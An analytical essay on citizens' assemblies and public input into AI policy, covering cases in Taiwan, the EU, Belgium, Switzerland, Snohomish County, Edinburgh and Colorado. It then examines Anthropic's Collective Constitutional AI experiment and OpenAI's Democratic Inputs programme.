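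A referendum might have settled the quarrel, but the members had chosen to send nearly all their proposals to parliament. They did want a referendum on adding the environment to the constitution, and in December 2020 Macron promised one. Under the procedure he chose, both houses of parliament first had to pass the same text. The Senate, where his opponents had a majority, wanted weaker wording, and in July 2021 the government gave up on the referendum.

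### Taiwan: an online assembly and a law against scams

Of the four cases, Taiwan's bears most directly on AI, and accounts of its effect differ the most. By 2023, Taiwanese Facebook users were seeing many advertisements in which a fake version of a celebrity, often made with AI, recommended an investment. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister until May 2024 and has since proposed assemblies on frontier AI, presents what followed as a success for deliberation. According to Tang, three ideas for regulating advertisements survived an assembly's final vote, and more than 85 per cent of members were happy with the package. Tang says the package then became law, and deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent in 2025. In another talk, Tang adds that the legislature passed the measures quickly even though no party held a majority.

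The Ministry of Digital Affairs' own report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, describes the event in the most detail. The ministry commissioned a Taiwanese university to run the event with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. It sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers from 111, the official government number, and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of 0.9 per cent. On the afternoon of 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in 44 groups of about ten. Twelve groups consisted of digital industry workers, some of whom the organisers had recruited through companies and social networks.

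Software moderated the groups without a human, managing the speaking order, limiting each person's time and prompting quiet members to talk. Each group watched two videos of about four and a half minutes, discussed policy options with the arguments for and against, and sent questions to a panel of experts. Although the ministry called it an assembly, the event was a deliberative poll. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, notes that 436 people completed both surveys.

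These people were much better educated than the public. About 88 per cent had at least a college degree. To match the workforce, the organisers had aimed for 53.6 per cent of the group to need a computer or the internet for their job, but ended up with 92.7 per cent. They weighted the answers by sex, age and region, which does little to correct either imbalance.

The table shows the share of participants who agreed with some of the proposals. The ministry published the later figure and the change, and subtracting the change from the later figure gives the earlier one.

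| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that harm information integrity by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass a review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
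| Platforms should detect and label posts with AI-generated content | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Support for most proposals fell a little after discussion, but support for disclosing algorithms fell sharply. That drop is the best sign that the afternoon's discussion made people think, since they had evidently heard an objection they hadn't considered. The high figures elsewhere are less informative. More than 85 per cent of participants gave primary responsibility to the platforms and a similar share gave it to the government, so many must have agreed with both.

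None of this was a vote on a package of rules for advertisements. The four topics were self-regulation versus government supervision, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to information integrity, help users maintain it and raise standards. These topics covered scam advertisements only indirectly. Several survey items reached about 85 per cent, but the ministry's report contains no final vote on three ideas and no figure for people who could "live with" them.

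The Ministry of Digital Affairs promised little in its announcement after the event, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*. It called the participants' views "important references" for AI policy and said the next step was a meeting about the evaluation of AI systems. Tang held that meeting with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in April. According to the ministry's transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang described the assembly's participants as "a microcosm of our population".

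The law itself moved fast. The Cabinet approved a package of anti-fraud bills on 9 May, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 12 July, according to Chung (2024), in *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*, and the president promulgated it on 31 July. The law firm Winkler Partners sets out its main provisions in *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*:

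- Platforms must verify who places and who pays for an advertisement, for example with a digital signature, and name them in it.
- An advertisement with an AI-generated likeness of a person must carry a label to that effect.
- Platforms must remove or block a suspected scam within 24 hours of an official notice.
- A platform that fails to act may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser.
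- In serious cases the authorities may restrict a platform's traffic or block access to it.

The duty to verify and name advertisers began on 1 January 2025. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million, about US$34,000, over two advertisements that did not name the people behind them.

Several of these provisions are older than the assembly. On 13 April 2023, eleven months before it met, the Cabinet approved a draft law on investment advertisements. The draft already included named advertisers, removal of illegal advertisements and joint liability for platforms, according to Tseng and Huang in *Executive Yuan passed draft amendments to "Three Anti-Scam Laws"*. By October 2023 the police could require a platform to take down a suspect investment advertisement within 24 hours or pay NT$120,000 (Taipei Times, 2023). The 2024 Act extended these rules to fraudulent advertisements in general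 and raised the penalties. Under enforcement rules the ministry published that September, a platform that missed the 24-hour deadline could be fined up to NT$25 million (Taipei Times, 2024).

The government also had its own reasons to act. Taiwan recorded more than 20,000 cases of telecom and online fraud in 2023, the highest number ever, according to *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, a review by the Control Yuan, the country's government watchdog. The review also lists two earlier action plans and a series of amended laws. In early April 2024 the Cabinet called ministries together to draft a dedicated anti-fraud law. Lo Cheng-chung, a law professor, welcomed the news in the Taipei Times (2024) and recommended European and British law as models.

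So the Act can't be traced to the assembly on the public evidence. The ministry says in its report only that the results "correspond" to the draft. The assembly is most likely to have influenced the label on AI-generated likenesses, which is absent from Tseng and Huang's summary of the 2023 draft and close to what participants supported. The assembly may also have reassured legislators that strict rules would be popular, which would matter in a parliament where no party had a majority. But participants favoured heavy fines and labels before they discussed them, so legislators could have learned much the same from an ordinary opinion poll.

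The fall in scams has several possible causes too. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, published by DKI APCSS, a US defence department institute, credits the ministry's automated detection tool with helping to cut scam advertisements from 77,000 a week to below 900. It also stresses co-ordination between agencies. Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation* credits the Act, but cites Tang as its source for the result.

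### Four routes from recommendation to law

The promises in these cases belong to a short range of options, from no obligation at all to a transfer of the decision.

| Route | What the authority must do | Who can still stop the proposal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Receive the results | The authority, without giving reasons | Taiwan, 2024 |
| Duty to respond | Answer each recommendation | The authority, if it gives reasons | Ireland, 2016 |
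| Guaranteed referendum | Hold a vote on terms fixed beforehand | The voters | British Columbia, 2004 |
| Delegated power | Carry out the decision | The courts, or whoever can withdraw the power | Michigan, since 2018 |

France is hard to classify. The convention was legally advisory, but the president had suggested it would have something close to delegated power, and that mismatch caused the bitterness afterwards. If he had promised less, the same law might have passed with fewer complaints.

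Citizens chosen by lot rarely have the power to make binding decisions, but in Michigan they draw the electoral districts. In 2018, 61 per cent of voters backed an amendment to the state constitution that took this task away from politicians. The state now chooses a commission of 13 registered voters by lot from a pool of applicants, with fixed numbers of Democrats, Republicans and people who support neither party. Its maps take effect without the legislature's approval, but courts can still review them, and in 2023 a federal court ordered the commission to redraw several districts around Detroit. The commission's authority comes from the 2018 vote rather than the lottery. Its task is also narrow, and the maps are redrawn every ten years, which limits how long a bad one can last.

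A duty to respond is useful because it makes any refusal public and specific. When the Irish committee declined to follow the assembly on non-fatal abnormalities, voters could see which recommendation had been rejected and who had rejected it.

### What a referendum adds

An assembly leaves almost everyone out. British Columbia's had 161 members in a province of about four million, and the other residents had no say in what it recommended. A referendum gives every eligible voter a say, including those who ignored the assembly's invitation or never received one. It also removes sampling error, and bias from relying on volunteers no longer decides the result. If the members are unlike the public, as they may have been on electoral reform, the public can reject their recommendation.

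A referendum also supplies authorisation. The voters of a state already have the right to change its constitution, which in Ireland is set out in the constitution itself, and a majority of them can bind the minority. This still falls short of consent, because about 43 per cent of registered voters in Ireland voted yes in 2018, and the law applies equally to those who voted no and those who stayed at home.

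The drawback of a referendum is that most voters have not heard the evidence. An assembly held beforehand can help by working out a proposal that a few careful people understand and can defend. Oregon, by contrast, convenes a panel after campaigners have put a measure on the ballot. About twenty randomly selected voters study the measure for several days and write a page of findings and arguments, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters. The panel does not change the measure or the rules of the vote, so it has much less power over the agenda than British Columbia's assembly had, and correspondingly less responsibility for the outcome.

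Someone has to decide what goes on the ballot and how large a majority it needs to pass. In British Columbia, a proposal won majority support but fell short of the required threshold, and in Ireland in 2024, the government rewrote the proposals before the public voted on them. A promise of a referendum is therefore most useful when it also specifies the wording, the threshold and who may change them.

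No authority can make such a promise to a global assembly, because none has the legal power to call a vote of the world's population or enforce the result. Most resolutions of the UN General Assembly are recommendations, and each member government has one vote, so India's counts the same as Tuvalu's. The Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

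The nearest substitute would be a treaty that each country put to its own voters, as some European countries have done with European Union treaties. Each vote would authorise only that country's government to join. Countries that voted no, or that held no vote and chose not to sign, would stay outside. This is a serious gap for AI, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, which have never held a national referendum, and the US constitution does not provide for one.

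## Public panels on AI in Europe and the United States: who sets the question

The French and Irish governments altered their assemblies' proposals after receiving them. An organiser can also shape the result beforehand by choosing the question, the briefing material and the experts. Members may then write the recommendations themselves, and believe in them, without knowing which arguments the organiser left out.

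Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, argue that two European panels gave members no real chance to contest official policy that large technology companies had lobbied heavily over. The European Commission held one panel, on virtual worlds, in 2023. The Belgian government held the other, on AI, in 2024, while it presided over the Council of the EU. Petit and Oleart call this citizenwashing, though they accept that a panel may honestly agree with official policy.

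### Two panels in Brussels

The Commission's panel of 150 people from across the EU met for three weekends, two in Brussels and one online. The Belgian panel's 60 members, all Belgian, met in Brussels for three weekends. Missions Publiques, the consultancy that had organised France's climate convention, ran both panels with partner firms. It had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose virtual worlds as the topic.

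Petit and Oleart attended every session of both panels, took field notes and interviewed organisers. They also grouped the recommendations by theme and catalogued the experts by employer. Participant observation can pick up things that an official report leaves out, such as a moderator cutting someone off. But it depends heavily on the observers' judgment, and in Belgium Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking working groups. Before this study, Oleart had also criticised the EU's earlier citizens' panels for shutting out political conflict.

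They group their evidence under framing, process and outcome. On framing, the Commission asked members what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left no room to answer that the EU should not promote them at all. The first benefit listed in its information kit was trying on clothes virtually before buying them online. The Belgian organisers handed out no briefing on AI, but circulated a list of books and films that included two books by Microsoft executives, along with *Black Mirror* and *Blade Runner 2049*.

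Petit and Oleart say, less convincingly, that the Belgian questions also took the development of AI for granted. The organisers asked for members' views on the further development of AI in Europe, on its risks and opportunities, and on what governments and companies should focus on over five years. A member who wanted Europe to slow down could have said so in reply to any of these.

The evidence on process is stronger. Members of the virtual worlds panel sent questions to a committee of experts but got the answers only at the end of the first weekend, after they had begun their recommendations. An improvised comedy troupe answered the questions alongside the experts. At the second session, a director from Renault spoke and the organisers played a three-minute promotional video about the company's "industrial metaverse", with no critic to respond. One member was still asking what the metaverse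 was on the second day of the last session.

In Belgium, a panel member pointed out that speakers on AI in warfare kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel, and a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Trade unions and groups that campaign on data rights were missing. The organisers thought members had been very critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the experts for the last one to "re-balance" this.

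The virtual worlds panel made 23 recommendations. More than a quarter concerned research, innovation and the labour market, while only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties for companies. In July 2023 the Commission published its policy on virtual worlds and cited the panel mainly where it supported the Commission's arguments. The Belgian panel produced nine "visions", which favoured private investment, low taxes and partnerships between government and business. It came too late to affect the AI Act, because the EU institutions had reached a deal on the act in December 2023. The Belgian foreign ministry promised to pass the visions on to politicians, and the organisers described the panel as partly a message to society.

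### Steering, agreement or vagueness

Petit and Oleart infer from the match between the panels and EU policy that the organisers steered the members, but the members may have agreed with the policy anyway. Suppose a steered panel endorses official policy 90 per cent of the time, and an unsteered one does so 70 per cent of the time because the policy is popular. If the initial probability of steering was 50 per cent, an endorsement raises it only to 56 per cent. If an unsteered panel would endorse the policy just 20 per cent of the time, an endorsement raises it to 82 per cent. The inference therefore depends on how popular the policy was beforehand, and the article includes no survey that would establish this.

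The match could also result from vagueness. The Belgian organisers asked for broad visions that did not commit the EU to a course of action, and almost any government could claim to share such a vision.

Several kinds of evidence would help tell these explanations apart:

- A survey of members before the first session, with options such as "the EU should not fund this", would show whether they arrived in favour.
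- Successive drafts would show whether critical ideas had wide support early on and disappeared after an expert or facilitator stepped in.
- Coders could compare the recommendations with the programme of a digital rights group as well as with EU policy. If the text matched both equally well, it was probably just vague.
- Organisers could divide members at random into two panels with different questions and experts. If both reached the same conclusions, steering would be an unlikely explanation.

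The last test is the most convincing but needs large panels. With 75 people on each side, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 16 percentage points, and more once members influence one another.

On the existing evidence, the Commission clearly controlled the agenda, as its published question shows. The change of experts in Belgium is the best evidence of an attempt to move opinion, but the nine visions still mention risks 14 times, so nobody knows whether it worked. The broader charge that the panels existed to legitimize a policy already decided is plausible for Belgium, given the timing, but unproven for the Commission. Hiring Missions Publiques doesn't guarantee a compliant panel, since the French convention made proposals that the president rejected. Its members had more time and legal help, which probably made them harder to influence.

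### Panels with other questions

Organisers of other recent events on AI have given participants more or less control over the agenda.

| Event | Who chose the question | Could participants add options? | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU virtual worlds panel, 2023 | The Commission | Yes, within the question | The Commission cited the panel in its policy |
| Belgian AI panel, 2024 | The foreign ministry and its contractors | Yes, as broad visions | The ministry promised to pass them on |
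| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | A university AI centre chose the subject, and members chose the issues | Yes | The centre published the proposals |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | County councillors and a non-profit | Yes, within the county's remit | The council received the report |
| Edinburgh, 2026 | The university | Yes, but the university wrote the final list | The university sent recommendations to two governments |
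| Stanford poll on Colorado's law, 2025 | The organisers, using an existing law | No, they judged set proposals | The state replaced the law |

The Swiss assembly gave its members the most freedom. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. They wrote to 7,000 random addresses and received 734 replies to a survey on AI. Of the respondents, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days in November 2025, and the organisers chose 40 of them by weighted lottery. Members sorted their concerns into eight groups, narrowed these to five issues and wrote 20 proposals. The five issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human output from AI output, and responsible use.

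AI companies would not welcome some of the proposals, such as a levy on providers whose systems permanently destroy jobs and an independent body to audit AI. But members also wanted lasting public funding for AI research and development. Because this panel chose its own issues, its support for public investment in AI makes it more believable that the members in Brussels sincerely favoured such investment too.

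However, the Swiss host, EPFL, had an interest in that proposal, because the members named it as one of the institutions to fund. A professor from its AI centre gave the opening talk and spoke again the next day. Trust in universities could also explain the choice without any influence from the host, since 57 per cent of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10 per cent trusted technology companies. Members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but they could not easily have judged it on any arguments it left out. They also came to see AI more favourably on average, though without a control group the cause is unclear.

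Even with an open agenda, the members' priorities differed from the public's. In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When respondents chose policy priorities for Switzerland, 21 per cent of their choices went to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI and 9 per cent to preventing unemployment and supporting workers. The assembly made work one of its five issues, but none of its proposals deals specifically with loss of control. Members did ask in the preamble for limits on what AI systems may decide by themselves. They may have cared less about loss of control after discussion, or thought that Switzerland could do little about it.

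### Snohomish County and the limits of a remit

In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, two councillors from opposing parties suggested AI as the subject of an assembly. The council approved the plan three to one, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). Jillian Youngblood of Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly, said members would start with "a blank page". But an early notice, the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, described the task as deciding how the county should use AI to make services "more effective and efficient". That wording left out the question of whether the county should use AI at all, and some members had come hoping it wouldn't.

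Sources disagree on how many people took part in the Snohomish County assembly. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* mentions 15,000 invitations and 40 members, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) puts the number at 29. The voting supports the lower figure. Recommendations needed 80 per cent to pass, and one against using AI to replace whole departments failed with 79 per cent. With 29 members, 79 per cent is 23 votes, one short of the threshold, but no number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79 per cent.

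The assembly approved 35 recommendations. Members wanted people to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and a new board with independent experts and residents to oversee the county's systems. Leaders of AI companies had spoken to the assembly, so hearing from industry does not always produce recommendations that suit the industry.

One member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators were "very dismissive about our environmental concerns" and kept bringing the group back to the set subject. Youngblood defended this in Sanford's *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (2026), saying the assembly had a specific question to answer for the council, and told KNKX that the facilitators had to concentrate on what the county controls directly. But the county did control part of what Rhodes wanted to discuss. In June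 2026 the council halted data centre development for at least six months, as Richmond reported in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (2026). Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to add them to the report as an appendix.

The Herald expected the council to say which proposals it would adopt and why. Members presented their report on 8 July, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Jared Mead, one of the two sponsoring councillors, had told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything but that he would be disappointed if it filed the proposals away. No decision on individual recommendations has been reported since.

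### Edinburgh and Colorado

Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026) describes a one-day meeting that the University of Edinburgh held in March 2026 with 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the public. It does not mention choosing participants by lottery. The meeting was not a citizens' assembly, although its best-known recommendation was to create one. Participants at each of 13 tables wrote three policy actions on cards. The university turned the results into 16 recommendations, which it says are not a verbatim record.

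Several of these ideas would benefit the university, including long-term funding for the national supercomputer it hosts and a standing citizens' assembly on AI with the university as "institutional partner". At least 10 of the 13 speakers worked at the university. According to the institute, several tables independently called for a standing assembly. Participants may well have wanted the other ideas too, but readers can't tell which ideas came from the tables and which the university added or sharpened, because it has published its own summary instead of the cards.

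The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's poll, by contrast, gave participants a fixed list of proposals. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the provisions of Colorado's 2024 AI law in October 2025. The law dealt with software that makes or influences decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing, so participants did not consider rules for generative AI, such as chatbots.

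The lab also surveyed control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans. These groups answered questions about the same list of proposals, so their answers cannot reveal a bias in the list. The Colorado group was also small, with a margin of error of at least about 14 points for a result near 50 per cent.

Colorado has since dropped much of what the participants discussed. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement law that takes effect in January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law removes the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing discrimination law instead (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). It also drops the requirement that companies using such software have a detailed risk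 policy and complete a lengthy impact assessment.

A working group that included the head of Colorado's chamber of commerce unanimously backed the new framework, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Stanford organised the poll of 254 people, and legislators did not have to respond to them. The working group could change the proposals, so it had far more power over the agenda than the poll's participants.

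### Whether discussion can undo a frame

Defenders of mini-publics reply that discussion makes people harder to manipulate. Calvert and Warren argue in a 2014 chapter, which Petit and Oleart cite for their definition of framing, that mini-publics might overcome framing effects. An experiment published in 2003 by James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gives the idea some support. Participants' opinions of a campaign finance bill shifted depending on whether the article they read stressed free speech or the influence of special interests. This effect remained after discussion among people who had read the same version, but disappeared when groups included readers of both.

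So discussion countered the effect when members had heard competing accounts. Everyone at the Commission's panel received the same question and briefing, so they were more like the groups in which the effect persisted. Panel members bring their own ideas, and some push back, as Rhodes did in Snohomish County and the member who mentioned Israel did in Belgium. But the facilitators decided that Rhodes's proposals would go in an appendix, and the moderator decided who spoke next. If the organisers control the procedure, members can resist a frame more easily in conversation than in the final report.

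### Safeguards

One safeguard is to let citizens choose the subject. In Belgium's German-speaking region, a permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot from former assembly members, has set the agenda for citizens' assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament must respond to the assemblies' recommendations. This makes it hard for a government to avoid an awkward subject within the region's powers. The Swiss assembly used a weaker version, in which the host chose the subject and members picked the issues within it.

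Members can also call their own witnesses. Several members of the Snohomish County assembly wanted to question the county staff who use AI, but the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. A rule letting members summon any county employee would have allowed this. The safeguard is still limited, because members can ask only for witnesses they know about. Petit and Oleart criticise the Belgian panel for ignoring the badly paid workers in poorer countries whose labour AI depends on, and a member who had never heard of these workers would not think to invite one.

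An independent oversight board can fill such gaps if it includes people who disagree and has the power to change the question, the briefing and the list of speakers. A board with a trade unionist and a digital rights campaigner would probably have noticed that the Belgian panel was hearing from neither. Kyi and colleagues propose a similar check for assemblies on data collection, with several interested parties briefing the members. But a committee's independence depends on how it is appointed and what it is asked to do. The Commission's panel had a committee of experts that helped frame the issue. In Snohomish County, the organisation responsible for the independent evaluation had also advised on the assembly's design.

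## Anthropic and OpenAI: public input into the rules for model behaviour

Chatbot developers decide whether their models will write a speech for a political candidate, produce erotica or tell a user that the moon landing was real, and these rules affect hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public about such rules. The organisers of a policy panel can influence its recommendations but need a government to act on them, whereas a developer can both run the consultation and carry out the outcome. Both companies have published enough about their methods for outsiders to trace an opinion from the person who gave it to the wording of a rule or the training of a model. Neither company used a civic lottery or had participants discuss the questions with one another, so these exercises were closer to surveys than to citizens' assemblies.

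### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Developers commonly train a chatbot by paying people to compare pairs of its answers and then rewarding the kind of answer they prefer. Outsiders cannot see what standards these people applied. Anthropic's alternative, Constitutional AI, uses the company's constitution, which in 2023 was a list of principles. The model drafts answers to risky requests, criticises them against one of the principles, rewrites them and learns from the rewritten versions. It then produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Anthropic uses these choices to train a scoring model, then trains the chatbot to earn high scores. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, argues that the method makes a model's values easier for the public to understand and debate. Because the principles are in plain English,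 members of the public could also write them.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project to use public input in setting the rules for a model's behaviour. The researchers came from the two organisations and were evaluating their own method, but they published the votes and their code for others to check.

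The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which the company's tools did not track. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, 42 per cent of Americans had not heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large group. Many of those people have probably used chatbots since without seeking them out, for example when contacting a bank.

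Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. They could not reply to a statement or explain a vote. The website told them that their rules would train a chatbot. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples of usable rules, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own, which cut down on duplicates. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person.

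The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant to training, which left 275 statements. One of the deleted rules was "The AI should report illegal activity". The researchers deleted it based on what was technically possible in 2023, which was reasonable because chatbots then had no way to report anything. But models can now send email and fill in web forms, so whether they should contact the authorities, an issue participants had raised, has become a real question.

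### From votes to principles

Polis treats each participant's votes as a row of numbers, with one column for each statement. Principal components analysis reduces these columns to two dimensions that preserve as much of the variation between people as possible, so people who vote alike appear close together on a map. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers ended up with two groups. Their diagram gives the sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants they report, but the larger group was about twice the size of the smaller one.

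They ranked statements by what Polis calls group-aware consensus. This is the share of one group that agrees with a statement multiplied by the share of the other group that agrees:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one support a statement, about 86 per cent of all participants agree with it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.67. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups is equally popular overall but scores 0.74. Only the second statement would have entered the constitution, because the cut-off turned out to be 0.723.

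*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair, since a statement needed far more than a simple majority to be included and a third of the participants could keep it out. But the formula protects only minorities large enough to form their own group. If 50 members of a small religion were all in the larger group and all voted against a statement, they would lower that group's support by only 7 points. If everyone else in that group and 80 per cent of the other group supported the statement, it would still score 0.74 and pass.

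Huang and colleagues based the cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution. They counted 95 separate ideas in it, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted a fair comparison, and they feared that a very different text might not work with the training method, which they had not changed. They also considered including every statement and giving the more popular ones more weight, which would have kept some contested rules in the constitution.

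Finally, the researchers merged statements that said the same thing and reworded each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Several people did the merging independently and then settled their differences, which limited each person's influence. The researchers gave every principle the same weight, regardless of how much participants had cared about it.

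About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more stress on objectivity, clear answers and adapting to people with disabilities. Most of its principles described what the model should do, while most of Anthropic's described what it should avoid.

Participants agreed surprisingly often. The researchers measured division on each statement as 1 minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a vote of about 88 to 12 if nobody passes. They think this suggests that public input could bridge partisan divides. But such general statements are easy to agree with. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be honest and respectful, but people may still disagree about whether a particular answer on abortion meets either standard. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest asking people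 to judge specific cases.

### What the training changed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the data, settings and number of training steps the same. They tested both models on knowledge and mathematics, and asked paid raters to talk to both and choose the better response. They converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

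| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The public constitution did not make the model less capable. The result on harm was barely statistically significant, and the other results were not significant. A gap of 22 points means raters would choose one model over the other about 53 times in 100. The paper labels this row "harmfulness" in the table but calls it harmlessness in the text, so it is not entirely clear which model did better.

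The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test that asks questions the given information cannot answer, such as which of two people is bad with technology, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories. The improvement was comparatively large on disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they could not measure how much scores vary between training runs.

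On a benchmark built from American opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers that were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which does not answer surveys the way people do. A model can therefore follow the public's rules without sharing the public's views, and a developer that wanted to respect public opinion would have to decide which of the two it meant.

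In other conversations the same model was more forthcoming. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. This again fits a constitution that favours evidence. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers picked prompts they expected to bring out differences, and they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Participants also did not say what should happen when two principles conflict, as when the most helpful answer is also one that the model cannot be sure of, and the researchers left that to the model.

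The model trained on the public constitution remained a research prototype. However, when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this experiment. A vote by members of the public had therefore contributed to the training of a widely used product. Anthropic chose this one idea out of 95, and nobody had promised the participants that any would be used.

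### Who wrote the 2026 constitution

In May 2023 Anthropic said that it hoped to increase participation in designing constitutions. The public had no evident part in its current constitution, dated 21 January 2026. The credits in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) list five people by name, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thank colleagues and external reviewers, but they don't mention public consultation. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted fifteen named reviewers from outside the company. Two are Catholic clergy: a Californian pastor with a degree in computer science and mathematics, and an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology.

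Expert reviewers may well have improved the text more than a thousand survey respondents would have. A moral theologian can spot a bad argument and has time to read the whole document. But Anthropic chose the reviewers, and fifteen people cannot show what the public would accept. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the document's significance depends partly on which outside actors may help shape it.

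The new constitution's form also makes the 2023 method hard to repeat. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved away from a simple list of principles. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) notes that the document is 84 pages long and written primarily for Claude itself. It explains the reasons for each value so that the model can apply them to new situations. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic still uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses.

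On Polis, people accept or reject one sentence at a time. An 84-page argument is harder to assemble that way because popular sentences do not necessarily fit together. But members of an assembly could read a draft over several weekends, question its authors and propose amendments, much as members of the French climate convention worked on legal texts. They could also settle a few contested points and leave the drafting to Anthropic. In Anthropic's newer method of public input, Claude interviews people about their opinions, but they have no part in the drafting.

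### The Collective Intelligence Project's recurring survey

After its alignment assemblies of 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project started Global Dialogues, a regular survey about AI. In each round, about 1,000 people from more than 60 countries answer questions, some in their own words, and vote on other participants' answers, much as people do on Polis. The project publishes the results openly and has used them in developing tests of AI models.

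A repeated survey can show how opinion changes as people get used to the technology, which a single assembly cannot do. It is less useful for comparing countries. A sample of 1,000 people from 60 countries averages about 17 per country, and results from so few people can easily be off by more than 20 percentage points. The survey has no formal link to any company's rules, and no developer is known to have changed how a model behaves because of it.

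### OpenAI's ten experiments

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering people outside the company ten grants of US$100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. The programme, called Democratic Inputs to AI, received nearly 1,000 applications. The winning projects included video discussions with an AI moderator and a method in which a model writes statements to represent the range of opinion in a group.

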